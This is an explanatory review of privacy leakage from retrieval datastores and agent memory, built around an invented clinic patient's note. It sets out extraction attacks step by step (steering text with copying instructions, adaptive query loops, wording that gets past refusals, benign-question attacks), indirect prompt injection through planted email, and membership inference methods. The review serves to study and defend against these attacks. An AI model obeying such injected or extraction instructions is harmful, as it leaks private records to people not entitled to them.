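# Privacy leakage from the retrieval datastores and memories of language model systems, and why research prototypes rarely include differential privacy or audit logs

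## How retrieval datastores and agent memory work

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of text, called the retrieval datastore, and gives them to a large language model along with the question. The datastore may hold an encyclopedia, but it may also hold patient notes, company email or a record of what a user has typed to an assistant, and that private text can then reach people who should not have it. Prototypes that researchers release seldom include two protections familiar from other kinds of database: differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one item can change a system's outputs, and audit logs, durable records of who read or wrote what.

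### A clinic note on its way to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and tried it on Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. The steps stay much the same when the text is private. Take an invented clinic note:

> Anna Weber, born 4 March 1971, came in on 12 May with numbness in both feet. She has had type 2 diabetes since 2015. She stopped metformin in April because of nausea. She asks us not to tell her employer about the diagnosis.

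Prompts have a limited length, so software first splits documents into short passages, or chunks. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), describes two methods. The simpler one cuts after a fixed number of characters and may separate sentences that belong together. The other uses a language model, often a small one, to cut by meaning. Suppose Weber's note is split into three chunks, covering her identity and symptoms, the trouble with metformin, and the request about her employer. The split affects privacy because it determines which facts are retrieved together. In this case, the metformin chunk doesn't contain her name.

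An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector database stores the embeddings along with the chunks or links to them, because the embeddings are used only to find passages and the language model needs the text itself.

Some weeks later another doctor at the clinic types, "What are the options for a diabetic patient who cannot tolerate metformin?" The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the retriever compares it with every stored list. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with an obvious meaning, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example,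 the question becomes (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). All the lists here have length 1, so the division changes nothing, and the metformin chunk scores 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.94.

| Stored passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet on the side effects of metformin | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| Weber's note: stopped metformin, nausea | (0.96, 0.28, 0.00) | 0.94 |
| Weber's note: name, date of birth, numbness, diabetes | (0.28, 0.96, 0.00) | 0.80 |
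| Weber's note: request about her employer | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 |
| Parking at the clinic | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.00 |

Top-k retrieval returns the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 2, the doctor's question retrieves the leaflet and an anonymous remark about nausea. With k = 3, it also retrieves Weber's name and date of birth. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k at 5 or 10. At k = 5, the search would return everything in this tiny datastore, including the passage about parking, because plain top-k retrieval returns k passages however poor the match. The score depends only on the text of the query and the passage, so any check on whether the person asking should see Anna Weber's information has to happen elsewhere in the system.

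*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines the retrieval step as R(q, D) = {d₁, …, dₖ}, where q is the question, D is the datastore and d₁, …, dₖ are the retrieved chunks. It defines the answer as y = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ), where G is the language model. The software pastes the chunks word for word into the prompt next to the question, and the model may summarise them or copy from them in its answer. Unless the operator has added a filter, only the model's own behaviour determines whether the answer reads "some patients stop because of nausea" or includes Weber's name.

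### The memory an agent builds for itself

An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions over many steps, such as sending email or filling in forms. Agent memory is the information it stores in one session and can use in later ones. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this memory as a loop. At step t, the agent receives an input xₜ and fetches relevant information from its memory Mₜ. The model then chooses an action aₜ, and an update function produces the next state of the memory, Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ), where oₜ is the feedback from the outside world and rₜ is any signal of success. Du writes that in a well-designed system, U appends new information, summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

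Suppose Weber uses such an agent for her calendar and mail. Du divides the agent's memory into four kinds, with names from psychology. Working memory is whatever is currently in the prompt. Episodic memory records single events, such as Weber moving a meeting on 12 May to go to the clinic. Semantic memory holds facts distilled from many events, such as that Weber has diabetes. Procedural memory holds reusable routines, such as the steps for booking on the clinic's website. *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses these names as design vocabulary, without suggesting that the software works like a brain, and traces many failures to designs that combine the different kinds in a single store.

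The usual way of fetching memories goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of a small town whose characters each kept a "memory stream" of timestamped observations. Its retrieval score adds up three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the system last retrieved the memory, so that a memory untouched for a day keeps 89% of its value and one untouched for a week keeps 43%;
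- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it stores the memory, with brushing one's teeth as the example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10;
- relevance, the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, which can rank private memories above more relevant ones. Suppose Weber asks her agent to write to her manager that she will be late on Friday. An old message about a late train scores 0.4 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 1.0 for relevance, a total of 1.5. A memory of her distress after last week's diagnosis scores 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5, a total of 2.4, so it goes into the prompt first. The importance rating favours emotionally weighty memories, many of which are private. Since retrieval also resets the recency clock, a sensitive memory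 that has been retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again.

Agents also write memories about their memories. In *Generative Agents*, whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the system gave the model the 100 latest records and had it pose three questions about them. It then retrieved material on each question and stored the resulting insights as new records with pointers to the old ones. Other systems save space in the prompt by periodically condensing older history into a rolling summary. Du points out that each pass drops details that occur rarely. For example, a single early instruction never to touch the production database tends to vanish by the third summary. Weber's request to keep her employer out of it is the same kind of instruction, but her diabetes comes up in dozens of records and would probably survive three passes.

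Developers have a reason to keep raw records after summarizing them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents free to retain, delete or consolidate their records mostly kept the raw ones, and did better on a stream of puzzles than agents forced to consolidate. Du disagrees in part, calling it "almost always wrong" to store every interaction verbatim because small talk gets in the way of retrieval, but also recommends backing up the summaries with an external store of full-fidelity raw records. Under either approach, the most complete and revealing records tend to stay on disk.

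A document collection grows differently from an agent's memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes knowledge sources that somebody else maintains from a store that the agent extends through its own activity, though it acknowledges that newer systems blur the distinction. Somebody at the clinic chose to index the patient notes, but nobody chooses each item that Weber's agent stores, and the stored text may come from a web page or a stranger's email.

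### Why developers keep private text outside the weights

Instead of using a datastore, the clinic could train the model on the notes, which would store the information in its weights. Du lists three problems with this: nobody can say where in the weights a user's birthday is stored, methods for removing it are still immature, and each new fact requires more training. With a datastore, the clinic can delete Weber's three chunks and their embeddings right away. DSK makes the same point in legal terms, noting that an operator can easily update stored data, delete it and disclose it to the person concerned. Because a datastore has separate entries, software can also check whether the doctor may see an entry before fetching it.

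Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built a system around this idea, though they were more concerned with copyright than privacy. They trained a model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text and put legally risky text, including medical text with personal details, in a datastore. Across 14 kinds of text, the datastore closed 90% of the performance gap with a model of similar size trained mostly on risky text. The separation therefore need not reduce quality much, although the 90% figure comes from a method that blends the model's next-word predictions with predictions based on similar stored passages. Putting passages in the prompt, as most RAG systems do, helped less with unfamiliar kinds of text.

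These advantages are real but limited. Deleting a chunk does not delete the answers that quoted it, and Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers, that these answers linger in logs, caches and conversation histories. In an agent's memory, the same fact may also sit in a summary and in several insights. A model with Weber's note in its prompt has the exact text, whereas a model trained on the note retains at most a diffuse trace. The first study of the question, *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), found no clear advantage for the datastore. It extracted 35 phone numbers, email addresses and web links from a model with private emails in its datastore and 28 from a model trained on them, though the datastore model leaked slightly fewer whole messages (591 against 620). The study too used the prediction-blending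 method, so its results are weak evidence about models that receive retrieved text in their prompts.

### Who might obtain the data

Arzanipour and colleagues offer a formal threat model, which specifies what an attacker can see and do. It classifies attackers by their access to the system and by whether they already know part of the training data or the datastore. A black-box attacker can only ask questions and read answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect some or all of the internals, including the embeddings and the weights of the retriever and the language model. A black-box attacker is called an Unaware Observer without prior knowledge of the data and an Aware Observer with it. The white-box equivalents are the Unaware Insider and the Aware Insider, who is the strongest of the four.

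Another user of the same system is an Observer. At the clinic, this might be a disgruntled receptionist with a login, who sees only answers but can ask as many questions as the system allows. The receptionist can phrase those questions so that the retriever fetches Weber's note and the model repeats it. Arzanipour and colleagues define verbatim leakage as a sensitive passage s from the datastore appearing inside the answer y, and suggest a similarity threshold to catch near-copies. Leaks can also be accidental, as in one of their examples, where somebody asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy and gets a patient's details along with the answer. Groups of agents have a similar problem because, Du reports, agents in current frameworks share either all their memory or none of it.

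Such a user may also want to know only whether a document is in the datastore, which is called membership inference. The fact that Weber has a file at a diabetes clinic is itself private. Arzanipour and colleagues define this attack as a game. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document that is in the datastore or one that is not. The attacker submits a question, receives the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document is in the datastore. The system protects membership if no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than chance. A useful system can hardly meet that standard, because an answer that uses a detail found in only one document reveals that the document is there. Differential privacy instead limits the attacker's advantage to a level the operator can set. The game also allows only one question, while real users can ask many.

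The outsider who plants content has no login. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, consider it realistic to assume an attacker who can add documents to the datastore but cannot read or delete what is there. The grid of Observers and Insiders does not cover the ability to write, which Arzanipour and colleagues treat separately as poisoning. Poisoning succeeds when the retriever returns a planted document for some chosen question. This is enough to spread a false claim, but to steal data the outsider also needs the system to send something back. The planted text therefore usually contains instructions, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. For example, an email to Weber might tell her agent to forward the last letter from the clinic to a certain address. If the agent saves the email to memory, the instruction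 can come back in later sessions, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) warns.

Anyone who obtains the stored files can read every chunk directly, without any of these tricks. This could be an administrator, a laptop thief or someone who finds a database with its permissions set wrongly. Filters on the answers and limits on the number of questions don't stop them. If only the embeddings leak, the thief can still reconstruct some of the text from them. In the 72 papers they reviewed, Bodea and colleagues found some proposals for protecting embeddings but no mention of protecting the original chunks that the embeddings point to.

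The unintended recipient does not attack the system. Weber is harmed as soon as her manager opens a message that begins "Anna will be late on Friday because of her diabetes appointment". The manager sees only what the agent sends, cannot ask for more and may not want to know. The formal definitions do not fit this case well. Verbatim leakage, as Arzanipour and colleagues define it, depends on the answer and not on who receives it, so it counts as a leak whether Weber's manager or her own doctor reads the note. Contextual integrity, the view that privacy holds when information flows only in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it, better describes what went wrong.

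Huang and colleagues excluded personal systems from their study, such as an email autocompleter that runs on the user's own mailbox, because an attacker has no way to access them. This seems right for a program that only suggests words to its owner. Weber's agent also serves one person, so no other user can query it, but it reads mail from strangers, writes to her manager, and keeps its memory in files on a laptop.

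## Extracting stored documents by asking questions

If the receptionist at Anna Weber's clinic used only a login and a chat window to copy patient notes out of the datastore, researchers would call it an extraction attack. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their queries from two pieces of text, one to steer the retriever and one to make the model copy the retrieved text. Most later attacks use the same method.

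The steering text is ordinary language on some subject. For example, a message about metformin retrieves the stored passages about it. The copying instruction tells the model to reproduce the material in its prompt. This often works because the retrieved passages and the user's message reach the model as one continuous text, and developers train models to do what users ask. The same kind of query can extract data from an agent's memory.

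The steering text and the copying instruction interfere with each other because the retriever embeds both. When Zeng and colleagues used a long copying instruction, it made up so much of the message that different steering texts produced similar embeddings, and the retriever fetched fewer distinct passages. With a one-word instruction or none, the retriever fetched more varied passages, but the model copied little. A short, specific instruction worked best.

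The steering text depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, it might be the name of a disease or the words that usually come just before a phone number. For untargeted attacks, which try to extract as much of the datastore as possible, Zeng and colleagues used random passages from a large web crawl. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same two-part query and also distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks.

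### What counts as extracted

The percentages reported in extraction studies are not directly comparable, partly because the studies differ in how closely an answer must match the stored text to count as a leak. Zeng and colleagues count a verbatim leak when an answer repeats at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row. For looser matches, they and many others use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The recall version divides the length of that series by the length of the stored passage, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as a leak.

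Weber's note contains the eight-word sentence "She stopped metformin in April because of nausea". If the answer is "The patient stopped metformin in April after nausea", five of the eight words appear in order, so it scores 0.63 and counts as a leak. If the answer is "Nausea made her give up the drug last spring", only one word matches and the score is 0.13, although the reader learns nearly the same thing. Some studies therefore also compare the embeddings of the answer and the passage, which measures similarity in meaning.

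The percentages also have different denominators. Suppose the clinic's datastore holds 10,000 passages, each query retrieves 5, and 200 queries extract 600 different passages. The attacker has recovered 6% of the datastore, but 60% of the 1,000 passages that 200 queries could have returned. The 6% measures the harm to the clinic, while the 60% measures how efficiently the attacker used the queries.

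### The 2024 experiments

Zeng and colleagues filled one datastore with about 500,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail became public, and another with about 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients from the website HealthCareMagic. Every query retrieved two items. They sent 250 untargeted queries to a system running GPT-3.5-turbo. On the Enron datastore, these queries brought 452 different emails into the prompts. Of the answers, 116 repeated stored text verbatim, and the answers contained 208 distinct excerpts above the ROUGE-L threshold.

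Targeted queries were more damaging. On the medical datastore, 183 of 250 answers contained verbatim text, and 148 extracts concerned the disease named in the query. On Enron, Llama-2-13b-chat disclosed 256 items of personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Raising the number of items retrieved per query from one to four put more emails and dialogues into the prompt, but it helped the attacker less than one might expect because the models tended to copy part of only one.

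The same study found that retrieval changes where the leaked data comes from. Without retrieval, GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data included the Enron emails, disclosed 245 email addresses from that data over 5,000 prompts. With retrieved passages in its prompt, it disclosed at most 4 addresses from its training data. When those passages came from another collection of emails, it disclosed 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from that collection.

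Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested which models copy most readily. They built a datastore from 1,165 Wikipedia articles too new to be in the models' training data, and attacked ten open models with 230 old, unrelated questions as steering text. In the Llama 2 Chat family, the average ROUGE-L score, on a scale of 100, rose with size, from 80 at 7 billion parameters to 84 at 13 billion and 90 at 70 billion. Qwen1.5-Chat, with 72 billion, scored 99. The researchers also compared four models with versions that had not gone through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Instruction tuning raised the score by 66 points on average, which is strong evidence that the attack depends on the ability that makes these models useful as assistants.

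They then tested real products called GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT to which a creator can upload files. A plain copying instruction failed, so they first got the GPTs to output their hidden instructions, learned from these how the system searched uploaded files, and asked for the results of that search. All 25 GPTs they chose, from fields such as law, finance and medicine, leaked stored text, 17 after one query and 8 after two. Each query yielded about 750 words.

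With 100 queries to a GPT about Harry Potter, Qi and colleagues recovered 41.7% of the first book's 77,000 words, or roughly 32,000 words. With 100 queries to a GPT they had built on their Wikipedia articles, they recovered only 3.2% of 1,569,000 words, but this was more text, at roughly 50,000 words. In the Harry Potter test, the researchers also had two advantages that an attacker on a private datastore would lack, since they knew what the book was about and the model had probably been trained on it.

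### Choosing each query from the last answer

Random steering text wastes queries. In the medical experiment by Zeng and colleagues, 250 queries could have retrieved 500 different dialogues and retrieved 331. An attacker who reads the answers can do better, because each stolen passage hints at what else is in the datastore. Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, in *Pirates of the RAG*, a 2025 paper, automated this with a list of topic words, each carrying a score. Their program starts with one common word and then repeats the following steps:

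1. It draws three topics at random, favouring those with high scores, and has a small language model write some text about them.
2. It adds a copying instruction and sends the query. If no stored text comes back, it tries the next instruction from a short list.
3. It compares the returned passages with those it already has, and treats any pair with an embedding similarity of 0.95 or more as duplicates.
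4. It takes new topics from the new passages and gives them the highest score currently on the list. It lowers the scores of topics that resemble the duplicates.
5. When every score has fallen to zero, it stops.

At the clinic, such a program might start with the topic "health", receive the leaflet on metformin, and add "nausea" and "diabetes" to its list. Querying those topics would lead it to Weber's note. Once queries about diabetes returned only passages it already had, it would lower that topic's score and move on to other illnesses.

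Di Maio and colleagues tested the program on three chatbots with 1,000 stored passages each. After 300 attacks it extracted 56% of the passages from a medical chatbot, against 38% for random web text. When they let it run until it stopped by itself, it extracted 96% of the medical passages, 79% of those from a children's educational assistant and 89% of those from a research assistant for chemistry and medicine. That took 4,305, 9,805 and 8,155 attacks respectively, some of which needed several queries. The attacker's software runs on a home computer and took about 13 seconds to prepare each query against the medical chatbot, so the full extraction needed some 16 hours of preparation, plus the chatbot's response time. The chatbots ran small open models, which readily followed the copying instruction.

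*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that do resist extraction. It treats the wording that gets an instruction past a model's refusals as a third component of the attack, alongside the steering text and the instruction. In its attack, SECRET, one language model proposes wordings and another scores the replies, in a loop that usually needs fewer than 16 trial queries to the target. Wordings that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the four models tested, also worked on the other three.

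Related documents tend to sit in clusters, and SECRET uses this to choose its steering text. It sends random passages of natural text until one retrieves an unseen document, then explores the neighbourhood by blending that document with details from an outside text. When the neighbourhood yields nothing new, it returns to random passages. Cohen et al.'s 2024 attack instead steers as far as possible from everything already stolen. He et al. argue that this fails because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and most directions away from the known documents lead to empty space.

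The SECRET attack was tested on 1,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues. Each query retrieved 10 of them, so a perfect attack would need 100 queries. The operators' prompts included an instruction not to disclose stored text. After 300 queries, SECRET had extracted 34% of the dialogues through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 46% and 49% through Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Five other attacks extracted nothing through Claude and at most 18% through any model. A dialogue counted as extracted only if the output differed from it by no more than about one character in ten. Returning only close matches to the query, or mixing public text into the datastore, reduced the amount extracted but did not stop the attack.

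In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini refused every query that lacked the optimised wording. With that wording, random exploration alone extracted 32.5% of the dialogues, and adding the search around known documents raised the figure to 54.2%. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the search by estimating how the datastore's topics are distributed and writing queries to match.

### Questions with nothing to refuse

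All of these attacks ask the model to copy text, and an operator can train or instruct a system to refuse such requests. IKEA, the attack introduced in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), instead sends only questions that an ordinary user might ask and collects the answers.

The program begins with the datastore's general topic, such as health care, generates a varied set of related concepts, and asks about one concept at a time. If the system replies that it doesn't know, the program becomes less likely to pick similar concepts again. If the system gives a substantive answer, the program looks for a new concept that is close to that answer but as far as possible from the last question, so that the next question explores the edge of the same subject. It drops the subject when questions or answers begin to repeat. An attacker who does not know the topic can infer it by asking the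 system and an ordinary language model the same questions and comparing their answers.

Wang and colleagues sent 256 questions to each of five datastores, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. They guarded the input with three defences at once: a classifier for malicious intent, a keyword filter and an instruction to the model not to leak. With these in place, three earlier attacks, including the Pirates procedure, extracted nothing from any datastore. IKEA's efficiency, the number of different documents extracted as a share of the possible maximum, was 0.87 without defences and 0.88 with them on the medical datastore, and changed little on the others. It was still 0.85 with an output filter that blocked answers overlapping too much with the stored text. The answers were paraphrases, with a verbatim overlap of only 0.28, so the filter had little copied text to detect.

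Refusing individual questions fails here because each one looks legitimate on its own, and only the sequence is unusual. A doctor at the clinic might ask how patients describe numbness in the feet, and a system that declined to answer would be useless to the doctor too. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on such sequences and tested another that looks for drift in meaning. Both caught nearly all of two earlier attacks. When tuned to raise a false alarm on 10% of legitimate use, the first caught 24% of the IKEA attack's activity and the second caught 11%. At a more tolerable false alarm rate of 1%, the first caught 3% and the second caught none.

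How much the attacker gains is less clear. Wang and colleagues worry mainly about copyright, and none of their measures counts names, dates of birth or other personal details, which a paraphrased answer may well leave out. They do show that an attacker can use the stolen knowledge. After asking 512 questions of a system with a Pokémon datastore, they built a substitute datastore from the answers. A model using the substitute got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while substitutes built from two earlier attacks scored zero. Wang and colleagues describe the substitute's performance in their abstract as close to the original's, but in another of their tests the original system answered 94% of Pokémon questions correctly.

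### Why some systems leak more than others

These studies used different datastores, models and numbers of queries, so their attacks are hard to compare. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six of the attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries each on datastores of scientific, medical, financial and Enron texts. They used fourteen language models in all.

Their central finding is that leakage is roughly a product. Retrieval coverage is the number of different passages that the queries bring into the prompt, as a share of the possible maximum. Instruction success is the share of queries that make the model copy at least one retrieved passage. With steering text from the Pirates procedure, the scientific datastore and the model Qwen3-8B, coverage stayed between 62% and 63% whichever copying instruction the researchers attached. Success varied widely:

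| Copying instruction from | Retrieval coverage | Instruction success | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 63.4% | 51.0% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 62.8% | 86.5% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| RAG-Thief, another 2024 attack | 63.4% | 99.5% | 63.1% | 63.2% |

A passage leaks only if the retriever fetches it and the model copies it. These two events are nearly independent, so multiplying their probabilities approximates the chance of a leak. An attacker can therefore combine the steering text from one attack with the instruction from another, and an operator can greatly reduce leakage by making either event very unlikely.

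Most of the difference between models came from instruction success. On the Enron emails, the queries of Zeng and colleagues had almost the same coverage with every model (83% to 87%), but Gemini 3 Flash copied text in response to 88.5% of them and Qwen3-235B to 0.5%. Qwen3-235B was still vulnerable to the RAG-Thief instruction, which succeeded 98.5% of the time. That instruction almost always failed with GPT-5.1, but the Pirates instruction worked on it. For each of the six main models, the best attack on the Enron emails reached between 64% and 88% of the possible maximum.

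Zhang and colleagues report that models which follow instructions more exactly leak more. Instruction success correlated with scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise requests about its output (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between models, and the example of Qwen3-235B suggests that much of the rest depends on which wording suits which model. Qi and colleagues give stronger evidence of a causal link because they compared the same models before and after instruction tuning.

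Leakage also rose with faithfulness, which is how closely an answer follows the retrieved passages. Operators want faithful answers because they contain fewer made-up claims. Summarising passages before the model saw them cut leakage sharply but made answers less faithful. Rewriting the user's question to improve retrieval helped the attacker, since it made clumsy steering text effective. Reordering the retrieved passages by relevance made no significant difference.

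Qi and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that models repeat their prompts because they use the context badly and pay too much attention to its beginning and end. In their tests, changing how the model encodes position lowered the share of text recovered from 89% to 58%. Both explanations may be right for the models each study tested. But the later result covers newer models and more configurations, and it fits Qi and colleagues' own finding that larger models copy more.

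The benchmark also shows that screening requests for malicious intent does little against an attacker who adapts. A classifier that did this cut most of the six attacks to below 1% of the maximum, because their instructions ask the model to repeat text. Zhang and colleagues then disguised the request as part of a programming or reasoning task. One disguised attack reached 59.6% with the classifier running, and 26.5% with an output filter added.

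IKEA scored poorly in this comparison, reaching at most 30.6% of the maximum and often less than 10%. But Zhang and colleagues measured copied text and had to add a copying instruction that IKEA was designed to do without. Their coverage figures are fairer to IKEA but mixed, at about 15% of the maximum on the scientific datastore and over 60% on the financial one. The Pirates queries covered more in most tests, so IKEA's advantage probably lies more in how it disguises its queries than in how it searches.

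### When the datastore is a graph

Some newer systems use a language model to turn documents into a graph before anyone asks a question. The model lists the entities in the text (people, things and ideas), records the relationships between them and writes a short description of each. The graph would link "Anna Weber", "type 2 diabetes" and "metformin", so her name would no longer be separated from the remark about metformin, as it happened to be after chunking.

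In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built graphs from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical dialogues and sent 250 queries to each system. In targeted attacks, a general request to repeat the context extracted almost nothing from the graphs, but a request for the retrieved entities and relationships with their full descriptions extracted a great deal. On the Enron data, with Microsoft's GraphRAG software and the model Qwen-Turbo, the answers contained on average 74% of the retrieved entities and 74% of the retrieved relationships, compared with 10% and 6% for a plain datastore. The attack also collected 727 items such as phone numbers and email addresses, compared with 48 from the plain datastore. On the medical data, it collected similar numbers of targeted items from the two kinds of system (201 and 207), perhaps because conversations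 about illness are harder to divide into separate entries than phone numbers are.

The original wording rarely leaked. In the untargeted attack on Enron, GraphRAG repeated 5,906 distinct excerpts, of which 109 came from the emails and the rest from descriptions that the software had written itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that graphs protect the source text better. Their comparison cannot settle this, because they used the same request for entities and relationships on the plain datastore, which also repeated hardly any text. Zeng and colleagues had used a request suited to a plain datastore, and nearly half their queries produced verbatim text. The original wording matters less to Weber than the link between her name and her diagnosis.

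The percentages above are shares of what each query retrieved. The targeted attack had leaked about 5% of the entities in the whole medical graph after 50 queries and over 27% after 250, and the share was still rising.

### Small datastores and short attacks

Put on a common basis, the headline results look very different from one another:

| Study | Datastore | Queries | Reported result | Share of the datastore |
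|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | about 500,000 emails | 250 | 208 close excerpts | about 0.04% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,569,000 words of Wikipedia | 100 | 3.2% of the text | 3.2% |
| Di Maio and colleagues | 1,000 medical passages | 300 or more | 56.2% of passages | 56.2% |
| He and colleagues | 1,000 medical dialogues | 300 | 34.0% of dialogues (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 34.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | about 112,000 medical dialogues | 256 | 0.87 of the possible maximum | about 0.8%, at four passages per question |
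| Zhang and colleagues | 577,401 emails | 200 | 88.3% of the possible maximum | at most 0.3% |

The studies that recovered a third or more of a private collection used 1,000 documents, which a busy clinic would exceed within weeks. Di Maio and colleagues also chose their 1,000 passages to cover many subjects, whereas a real datastore contains near-duplicates that use up queries. Larger collections take longer to extract, and later queries recover less. When Zhang and colleagues extended the Pirates attack, coverage was 30% after 500 queries, 63% after 2,000 and 84% after 6,000, and the last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points.

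The limits of 200 or 300 queries understate what a patient attacker could extract. They keep experiments affordable, and Zhang and colleagues add that a flood of queries might alert an operator. But an employee with a login can ask 20 questions every working day, or about 5,000 a year, without causing a flood. None of the main experiments models an operator who checks which user may see which document, limits the rate of questions or reviews the logs, so the results describe systems without these protections. Zhang and colleagues also tested only English text, and the newest models in their comparison, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, are about a year old.

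Every measure in the table gives every passage equal weight. If the clinic's datastore held 50,000 passages, a targeted query that returned only the passage with Weber's name and diagnosis would score 0.002%, less than an untargeted attack that returned ten passages of parking instructions. For someone whose records are in the datastore, the counts of targeted items that Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report are more informative than any share of passages extracted.

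Few cases of this kind of extraction have been publicly documented outside the laboratory. He and colleagues attribute this partly to organisations' reluctance to release the prompts behind a leak. Most of the evidence they cite comes from researchers who attacked live products, including 25 GPTs in a study by Qi and colleagues and 1,331 GPTs in a larger survey. In the survey, 618 GPTs exposed a total of 3,645 uploaded files, including a bank's internal audit records.

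## Inferring what is stored from answers, scores and embeddings

An attacker can learn what a datastore holds without getting the system to repeat any of it. Suppose an insurer has a letter in which Anna Weber's family doctor refers her to a specialist for numbness in both feet, without mentioning diabetes. If the insurer can establish that the letter is in a diabetes clinic's datastore, it learns that she may have diabetes.

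Membership inference of this kind requires the attacker to already have the document, and it reveals which collection the document belongs to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, consider this requirement impractical for private datastores, whose documents are usually unique. They are probably right about Weber's clinic note, but letters, contracts and emails have at least two holders. The test also has legitimate uses. Liu, Zhang and Long (2024), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed theirs partly for authors who suspect that a company has put their work in its datastore.

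### How presence shows in the answers

If a letter is in the datastore, a question about it brings it into the prompt, and the model can include details from the letter in its answer. If the letter is not there, the retriever returns other passages, and the model has to guess or respond that it lacks the information. All membership attacks measure this difference, in different ways.

*Generating Is Believing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced S2MIA, in which the attacker sends the first half of the document and compares the reply with the original using BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. The attacker also looks at perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote and tends to be lower when the original is in the prompt. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of each word, which many services do not return.

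Liu, Zhang and Long test whether a document is in the datastore by asking the system to fill in words missing from it. Their software divides the document into 5 to 20 equal stretches and hides the word in each that is hardest for a small language model to predict. It skips very common words and words next to another blank, so in Weber's letter "numbness" would be a better choice than "the". If the hidden word was misspelled, the software also accepts the correct spelling, since models tend to correct misspellings even when they have the original text. The attacker then asks the system to fill in all the blanks at once. On medical conversations, the system filled in about 90% of the blanks correctly when the document was in the datastore and about 20% when it was not.

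Both attacks involve odd-looking queries that contain much of the document. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced these with ordinary questions. Their Interrogation Attack works as follows:

1. A language model reads the document and writes a one-line summary and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details.
2. Another model answers the questions with the document in front of it, which gives the attacker an answer key.
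3. The attacker sends each question to the target system, with the summary in front to steer the retriever.
4. The attacker adds up the results as S = (1/n) Σ (1[rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ·1[rᵢ = "I don't know"]), where n is the number of questions, rᵢ is the system's answer to question i and gᵢ is the answer in the key. Each bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

With λ set to 1, a system that answers 24 of the 30 questions correctly, gets 3 wrong and responds "I don't know" to 3 would score (24 − 3)/30 = 0.7. The score penalizes "I don't know" more than a wrong answer because a system with the document in its prompt would rarely lack an answer.

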